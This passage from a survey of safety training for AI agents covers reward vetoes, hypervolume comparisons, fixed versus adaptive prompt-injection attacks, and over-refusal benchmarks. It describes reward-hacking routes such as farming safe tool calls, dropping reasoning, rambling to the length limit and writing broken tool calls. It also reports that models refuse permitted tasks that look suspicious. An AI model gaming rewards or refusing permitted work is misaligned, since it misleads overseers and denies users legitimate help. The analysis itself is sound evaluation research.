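This veto works even when every rollout in the group is unsafe. GRPO would give them all a safety advantage of zero, but the veto gives them all −λ. Song and colleagues say that a violating rollout always scores below a clean one, but this is guaranteed only if λ is greater than 5, because the five ranks of a clean turn can add up to −5. The veto also penalizes the harmless turns before the violation, so safety credit remains as coarse as before.

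Claude Opus 4.7 judged the trained agents, which all started from Qwen3.5-9B. With GDPO, the agent scored 0.74 out of 1 for care quality and committed serious violations in 7.6% of conversations. Adding only the veto cut violations to 2.8% but lowered quality to 0.72. Adding only the ranking and the per-turn rewards raised quality to 0.82, with violations at 6.8%. The full method scored 0.82, with violations at 2.1%. In this experiment, the ranking and per-turn rewards made up for the quality lost by adding the veto.

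### Farming safe steps

Rewarding each safe step can backfire. Suppose an agent earns 0.1 for every tool call that a judge labels safe, loses 1 for every call labelled unsafe, and earns 1 for paying a bill. The table compares this reward with two alternatives. One multiplies the task score by a check that no step was unsafe, as Kang and colleagues do. The other rewards progress, with 1 for paying the bill, 0.1 when the agent first learns the bill's details, and 0.1 when the account balance changes correctly.

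| Rollout | Reward for each safe call | Task score × safety check | Reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the bill once and pays | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Reads the bill 15 times and pays | 2.6 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Reads the bill 15 times and never pays | 1.5 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When each safe call is rewarded, an agent earns more by reading the same file over and over than by doing the task. An imperfect judge can reverse the incentive. If it wrongly labels 15% of harmless calls unsafe, each harmless call lowers the total reward by 0.065 on average. A task that needs 20 such calls then loses 1.3, more than the reward of 1 for completing it, so the agent does better by not starting. Once the rate of false alarms exceeds about 9%, the agent gains by avoiding calls rather than adding them.

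Song and colleagues reward the agent only for changes in the patient's state. These changes add up over a conversation to the starting level minus the final level, so the agent can't farm rewards by upsetting the patient and then calming them again. This method, called potential-based shaping, provably leaves the best policy unchanged. The researchers acknowledge that their ranking step weakens this guarantee, because ranks don't preserve the sizes of the changes.

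Rubrics limit farming more simply. A RUBAS score depends on the share of criteria a rollout meets, so extra safe calls don't add points. A rubric can also cap the number of calls, and it can require a particular call so that a rollout with no calls fails.

Agents can find other shortcuts. Loye and colleagues subtract 0.6 when the final reasoning is empty, because a model might drop its reasoning to satisfy the safety criteria. They give −0.5 to rollouts that reach the length limit, but a finished rollout can score −1, so an agent that would otherwise score below −0.5 gets a higher reward by rambling until it reaches the limit. The AgentDoG paper reports that a policy could exploit the safety reward by writing broken tool calls, which can't cause harm. The researchers leave such rollouts out of the update, so training neither reinforces nor discourages them.

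### Comparing the designs

Only the rule-based reward and RUBAS use the same starting model and tests, so the table cannot be used to rank all the methods. Changes are measured relative to the untrained model.

| Method | What the reward scores | Where credit goes | Model | Safety | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based reward, adapted from Sha and colleagues | calling tools, using safe tools, refusing | whole rollout | Qwen3-8B | average risk 52.7% to 24.2% | BFCL 83.7% to 80.8% |
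| MOSAIC | pairwise safety and appropriateness, format, length | whole rollout | Qwen2.5-7B | AgentHarm harm score 18% to 9% | Agent Security Bench tasks completed 90% to 84% |
| RUBAS | tool use, arguments, response, helpfulness | whole rollout | Qwen3-8B | average risk 52.7% to 15.9% | BFCL 83.7% to 79.5% |
| AgentDoG 1.5, both stages | judge's safety score, rule-based task score | whole rollout | Qwen3.5-4B | AgentHarm harm score 57.5% to 18.0% | AgentDojo benign utility 77.2% to 53.0% |
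| FATE | security, utility, over-refusal, valid tool use | whole repair | Qwen3-8B | AgentDojo attack success 81.2% to 54.0% | AgentDojo tasks completed under attack 13.2% to 39.2% |
| Kang and colleagues, both stages | task completion only, after safety demonstrations | equal share to each step | Qwen3.5-9B | OS-BLIND attacks avoided 5.0% to 64.3% | OSWorld tasks completed 41.8% to 54.2% |
| T²-GRPO | patient's state, care quality, safety veto | each turn and whole conversation | Qwen3.5-9B | serious violations 22.4% to 2.1% | care quality 0.47 to 0.82 |

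Attack success rates before training can differ widely even for the same model and benchmark. Yin and colleagues report a rate of 83.8% for the untrained Qwen3-4B on AgentDojo, while the RETA researchers measured 33.3% with their fixed attacks. Some methods are also trained on benchmarks that others use for testing. Agarwal and colleagues trained on Agent-SafetyBench, one of the four benchmarks in RUBAS's average risk.

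The choice of utility test matters just as much. After fine-tuning with safety examples, the AgentDoG model gained 5 points on BFCL but lost 43 on AgentDyn. Changing an agent's instructions can also change its safety score without training. When Agarwal and colleagues gave GPT-4o their safety check and refusal tool, its harm score on AgentHarm fell from 31% to 7%.

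## How the trade-off is measured

Designers who say their method gives a better trade-off between safety and utility are making a claim about its Pareto front, but most of their experiments measure only one point on that front. These experiments often use tests that make the utility lost by making an agent safer look smaller or larger than it is.

### What a fair comparison needs

A new method's agent may resist more attacks than an older method's but complete fewer of its users' tasks, as RETA's did compared with MetaSecAlign's on Qwen3-4B under adaptive attack. This could mean that the new method can reach combinations of safety and utility that the older one can't, or just that its developers gave safety more weight. They can find out by training several agents with each method, using different weights or limits, and comparing the fronts. He and colleagues report one RETA agent for each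 base model and say that more reward tuning might improve its trade-off.

A less demanding option is to match agents on safety and then compare their utility. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) defines the goal as completing as many permitted tasks as possible while keeping the rate of unsafe actions under a limit. It also keeps over-refusal separate from both scores, because an agent can fail a task without refusing it.

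Developers need to give every agent the same tasks, and the utility tasks have to be hard enough to reveal a loss. An easy test failed to show AgentAlign's damage to tool use. The software that runs the model also affects the results. When Yang and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 with identical tasks and tools in two agent programs, it completed 28.1% of one set of permitted tasks in Codex and 36.6% in OpenClaw. A training method could appear to gain eight points of utility just because its developers changed the program.

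### Hypervolume and what it hides

Researchers can compare two fronts by their hypervolume, the area that each front's policies dominate, bounded by a reference point.

| Policy | Share of attacks resisted | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| A, careful | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| A, bold | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.80 |

Measured from (0, 0), A's bold policy covers an area of 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64. Its careful policy adds a strip 0.15 wide and 0.60 high, bringing A's total to 0.73. B covers 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72, so A scores slightly higher. If the developer decides not to count anything below 50% on either objective and measures from (0.5, 0.5), B scores higher, with 0.120 to A's 0.105. The ranking therefore depends on the reference point, which researchers can choose freely.

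Hypervolume also doesn't show where the area comes from. If method B's developers add a policy that resists only 10% of attacks but completes every task, B's hypervolume rises to 0.74 and passes A's, although nobody would deploy that policy. Very different improvements can also add the same area. Cutting B's attack success rate from 10% to 1% adds 0.072, and so does raising its utility from 80% to 88%, but a developer worried about stolen money would not treat those as equivalent. Hypervolume is therefore useful for comparing fronts only alongside the points themselves.

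### Fixed attacks understate risk

He and colleagues tested an undefended Qwen3-4B model and seven defences against fixed attacks and adaptive ones, which keep revising the injection in response to the defended agent's behaviour. For each of the eight systems, they took the highest success rate among attacks of each kind. These worst cases averaged 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. The same comparison on Llama-3.1-8B gave a gap of 11.5 points.

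Part of the 20-point gap may come from the choice of cases. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on only 40, which the researchers had picked because the undefended model was already vulnerable there. Taking the highest rate also inflates results from small tests. If six equally strong attacks each had a true success rate of 30%, the highest of six independent 40-case results would average about 39%. With five attacks and 420 cases, it would average under 33%. (Results on the same 40 cases are not independent, so the real inflation is probably smaller.)

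Averaging the success rate over all attacks of each kind avoids the second problem. The table gives these averages, as percentages, for the undefended model and five of the defences. Spotlighting marks tool output as untrusted text, PromptGuard and PIGuard are classifiers that filter it, and DataSentinel and MELON look for signs that an injection has changed the model's behaviour.

| System | Attack success, fixed | Attack success, adaptive | Utility, fixed | Utility, adaptive |
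|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 33.3 | 32.1 | 44.5 | 57.5 |
| Spotlighting | 29.1 | 28.3 | 43.3 | 62.1 |
| PromptGuard | 10.3 | 27.9 | 25.5 | 56.7 |
| PIGuard | 3.3 | 33.8 | 33.8 | 65.4 |
| DataSentinel | 23.4 | 27.9 | 36.1 | 66.3 |
| MELON | 3.9 | 20.8 | 37.7 | 59.6 |

Every system has higher utility in the adaptive test because the selection also favoured cases where the undefended model could finish the user's task.

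PIGuard cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 33.3% to 3.3%, but on the 40 adaptive cases it did no better than the undefended model. The way those cases were selected can't explain this result. The researchers chose cases on which the undefended model had failed, which if anything favoured the defences. On clean tasks, PIGuard scored 63.9% and the undefended model 61.9%, so a test with only fixed attacks and clean tasks would suggest that PIGuard made the agent safe without reducing its utility. Fixed attacks can therefore make it look as if there is no trade-off when the defence hasn't made the agent safe.

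The success rate of an adaptive attack also depends on how long the attacker tries. Successful adaptive attacks on the Qwen model needed a median of 19 rounds of revision against RETA and 11 against MetaSecAlign, which He and colleagues take as further evidence of RETA's robustness. But the RETA median is based on only seven successful attacks, and a "round" means different things for different attack methods. Researchers should report the attacker's budget with the success rate, since more attempts could raise the rate.

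### What a small test can show

He et al. say that RETA keeps every adaptive attack below a 10% success rate. Their test has 40 cases, so each case counts for 2.5 percentage points. The strongest attack on the Qwen model succeeded in 3 cases (7.5%), and one more success would have made it 10%. The 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 3% to 20%. Pooling the six attack methods gives 240 rollouts, but all six use the same 40 cases, so the rollouts carry less information than 240 separate cases would.

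Small utility tests tend to miss a trade-off. RETA's Qwen agent completed one fewer of the 97 clean tasks than the undefended model. If we treat the two results as separate samples, the difference is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way, so the test is compatible with both no loss and a serious one. Reliably detecting a drop in completion rate from 60% to 55% would take about 1,500 tasks per agent. Giving both agents the same tasks and counting only those where their outcomes differ would reduce that number, though 97 would probably still be too few.

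The error margins that papers report may also leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of test questions. Zhan and colleagues report that SafeSearch's 7B agent answered 40.8% of Bamboogle questions correctly, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points over three runs. That deviation measures only variation between runs on the same 125 questions. The choice of questions gives the score a standard error of about 4.4 points, even if the agent behaves identically every time.

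Choosing the best of several agents biases the results in the method's favour. If a developer tests five agents on 40 cases and each has a true success rate of 50%, the best score will average about 59% over repeated tests. For the same reason, a front that joins the best measured points lies too far out, and its hypervolume is too large. Developers can avoid this by choosing agents on one set of tasks and reporting their scores on another.

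### When the judge also gives the reward

SafeSearch used the same language model, GPT-OSS-20B, to supply the safety rewards during training and to grade the finished agents. Training therefore rewards outputs that this model rates as safe, including harmful ones that it misclassifies.

Suppose an untrained agent gives 300 harmful answers in 1,000 and the judge misses 30 of them, so the measured harmful rate is 27%. If training removes every answer that the judge flags, the measured rate falls to zero but the true rate is still 3%. If the agent also learns to write more harmful answers that the judge misses, the true rate rises while the measured rate stays at zero. Errors like these understate how much utility is lost to reach a given level of safety.

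Zhan and colleagues checked their judge against human labels on 192 answers, 64 from each set of harmful requests.

GPT-OSS-20B matched the human safety labels on 89.1% of the answers. Claude Sonnet 4 did better, at 94.3%, and Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, did worse, at 78.1%. For helpfulness, the researchers compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings order every pair the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. Against the human ranking, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.55 and GPT-OSS-20B reached 0.50. A value of 0.50 means that the judge and the human labels agree on the order of roughly three in four pairs, ignoring ties. That is weak support for claims about small gains in helpfulness.

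GPT-OSS-20B, the judge used in training, mislabelled about 21 of the 192 answers. Claude Sonnet 4, which made about half as many mistakes, regraded three 7B agents (untrained, utility-only and SafeSearch) and found higher harmful rates than GPT-OSS-20B for each agent on all three request sets. GPT-OSS-20B therefore seems to have missed some harm.

It is unclear how much harm the training judge, GPT-OSS-20B, missed in SafeSearch, because two versions of the paper report different results. In one version, GPT-OSS-20B gave the trained agent harmful rates of 6.7% on RRB, 3.3% on StrongREJECT and 15.6% on WildTeaming. In the other, the rates were 2.2%, 0.2% and 1.9%. Claude's rates were 7.2%, 5.9% and 15.7%. If Claude graded the agent from the version with the lower rates, the training judge probably missed most of the remaining harm on WildTeaming. But Claude's rates are so close to the higher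 set that it may have graded the other version's agent. Claude put the utility-only agent's harmful rates between 34.5% and 91.5%, so either way the reduction is far too large to be an effect of the judge.

RETA's main results are less exposed to this problem. A language model scored the agent's reasoning during training, but the benchmark's own checks determined whether the agent had completed the attacker's task or the user's.

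### Refusing or unable?

An agent that fails a permitted task may have refused it or may not know how to do it. Developers who mistake refusals for inability overlook the utility lost to safety training, so the trade-off looks absent. Mistaking inability for refusal makes the trade-off look worse than it is, because developers then blame safety training for a weakness the model already had.

AgentBoundary, released in September 2026, separates the two by building four versions of each task around the same tools and workflow. In one family, the agent has to add a $50,000 invoice to a budget log:

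- The easy permitted version asks for a mock invoice in a test environment.
- The suspicious-looking permitted version describes the same harmless test in alarming words, such as "fabricated" and "manipulated".
- The routine-looking forbidden version asks the agent, in the language of audit preparation, to alter the real log and upload it to the company's financial system.
- The openly harmful version says that the purpose is to mislead auditors.

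Yang and colleagues count a failure on a permitted task as over-refusal only if the agent refused, stopped, gave an empty fallback or avoided a necessary step when it could still have finished safely. On forbidden tasks, a safe refusal counts as utility. The team generated the tasks with language models, had people check them, and ran 1,000 task families on 17 combinations of model and agent software. Language models also simulated the tools' responses and scored the rollouts. The table gives some of the results as percentages.

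| Model | Utility, suspicious-looking permitted tasks | Utility, all four versions | Safety, routine-looking forbidden tasks | Safety, all four versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7 | 65.9 | 99.5 | 99.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4 | 80.3 | 99.9 | 99.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7 | 82.9 | 99.5 | 99.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1 | 71.9 | 97.4 | 98.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B Uncensored | 90.2 | 51.4 | 66.4 | 72.3 |
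| SmolLM3-3B | 4.6 | 2.6 | 78.7 | 73.4 |

The uncensored Qwen model completed far more of the suspicious-looking permitted tasks than the standard one, so the standard model probably failed most of them out of caution. Yet the uncensored model's average utility over all four versions is 20 points lower, because that average also rewards refusing forbidden tasks. A developer who saw only the average would wrongly conclude that the standard model does more permitted work.

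Yang and colleagues publish scores for the easy permitted tasks only as part of the pooled figures, so their results can't always separate refusal from inability. If the four versions have equal numbers of valid results, SmolLM3-3B completed at most about 6% of the easy tasks, and GPT-5.5 completed between 35% and 100%. SmolLM3-3B's low score on the suspicious-looking tasks is therefore mostly due to inability, but the table alone doesn't show how many of GPT-5.5's failures were refusals.

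A second experiment gives better evidence on GPT-5.5. Yang and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter plug-in model to rewrite an agent's reasoning before each action, redirecting it when it leads towards a forbidden action and revising unjustified refusals. With the plug-in, GPT-5.5 completed 57.8% of the suspicious-looking permitted tasks, up from 28.7% with the same tools and prompt, so at least 29 points of its shortfall did not come from a fixed limit on its ability. Across ten configurations, the plug-in raised completion of these tasks by an average of 18.2 points and safety on the routine-looking forbidden tasks by 5.4 points. Its training data followed the same principle as the benchmark, though with different task families, so the gains may be smaller elsewhere.

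The plug-in also made GPT-5.5 less safe in a way that the two main scores don't capture. Its safety on the routine-looking forbidden tasks stayed at 99.5%, but its safety over all four versions fell from 99.4% to 95.5%, so the other three versions must have lost about 16 points combined.

Yang and colleagues describe their results as a difficult trade-off between utility and safety. In 16 of the 17 configurations, the most common failure on a matched pair was to handle the forbidden task safely but fail the permitted one. But Kimi K3 was as safe as GPT-5.5 on the forbidden tasks and completed twice as many of the permitted ones. For 14 of the 17 configurations, another configuration did at least as well on both scores and better on at least one. The exceptions are Kimi K3, Claude Opus 4.8 and the uncensored Qwen model, and Claude's inclusion depends on about four tasks in 1,000. Most of these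 systems could apparently be more useful without being less safe.

The utility scores are less certain than the safety scores. Human annotators and the automatic judge gave helpfulness scores within one point of each other in 91.0% of comparisons, but the scale runs only from 0 to 3 and the pass mark is 2, so a failing score of 1 from a human and a passing score of 2 from the judge count as agreement. Human annotators who scored the same rollouts gave identical helpfulness scores only 49.6% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the risk of tool calls.

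### Safety on unfamiliar tasks

Testing an agent on its training tasks can also make safety seem to involve no loss of utility, since the agent may behave safely only on those tasks. Slutzky and colleagues measured how well safe behaviour transfers to new tasks, using software that manages customer records. They wrote 30 task templates, such as creating an account with a given name and phone number, and set aside six for testing. GPT-5.2 demonstrated every task twice, once with safety rules in its instructions and once without. The rules included notifying the user before saving personal data and warning the user before entering an invalid phone number. A one-billion-parameter Llama model then learned to imitate one set of demonstrations without seeing the rules.

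The table shows how often the trained model's next action differed from its teacher's, as a percentage averaged over eight repetitions.

| Teacher | New examples of training tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the safety rules | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| Ignored safety | 15.8 | 16.9 |

On unfamiliar tasks, the error was nine points higher with the safe teacher. The pattern was stronger for a simulated drone learning to avoid forbidden regions or cope with disturbances.

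Slutzky and colleagues argue that this difficulty is partly inherent in safety, because the safe way to do a task can change sharply when the task changes slightly. They analyse a simple control problem in which a matrix Q specifies the task and K(Q) is the best controller for it. The Lipschitz constant of K is the largest change in the controller per unit of change in the task. They prove, under several technical conditions, that

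$$\mathrm{Lip}(K_{\text{safe}}) \ge \frac{\alpha^3}{\|A\|\,(2 + 4\|B\|^2\|R^{-1}\|)} \, \mathrm{Lip}(K_{\text{unsafe}})$$

where A describes how the system's current state carries over to the next step, B the effect of the agent's actions, R the cost of acting, and α (at most 1) how far their extremes line up. If α, ‖B‖ and ‖R⁻¹‖ are all 1, the fraction is 1/(6‖A‖). It exceeds 1 only when ‖A‖ is below about 0.17, so the theorem doesn't always guarantee that the safe controller is harder to learn. In the researchers' simulations it consistently had the larger constant, even when the conditions of the proof did not hold.

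The language-model result is weaker evidence about safety because it measures imitation. An error of 25.9% doesn't mean that a quarter of the agent's actions were dangerous. An action counts as correct only if its text exactly matches the teacher's, so a warning with slightly different wording would count as an error. The model also had to infer the rules from examples, whereas a developer could put them in its instructions. Both the exact matching and the missing instructions may exaggerate the gap. Reinforcement learning, which the experiment didn't use, might transfer better or worse.

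Developers can still check for the problem by holding out whole kinds of task, not just new examples of familiar ones, as He and colleagues did with RETA.
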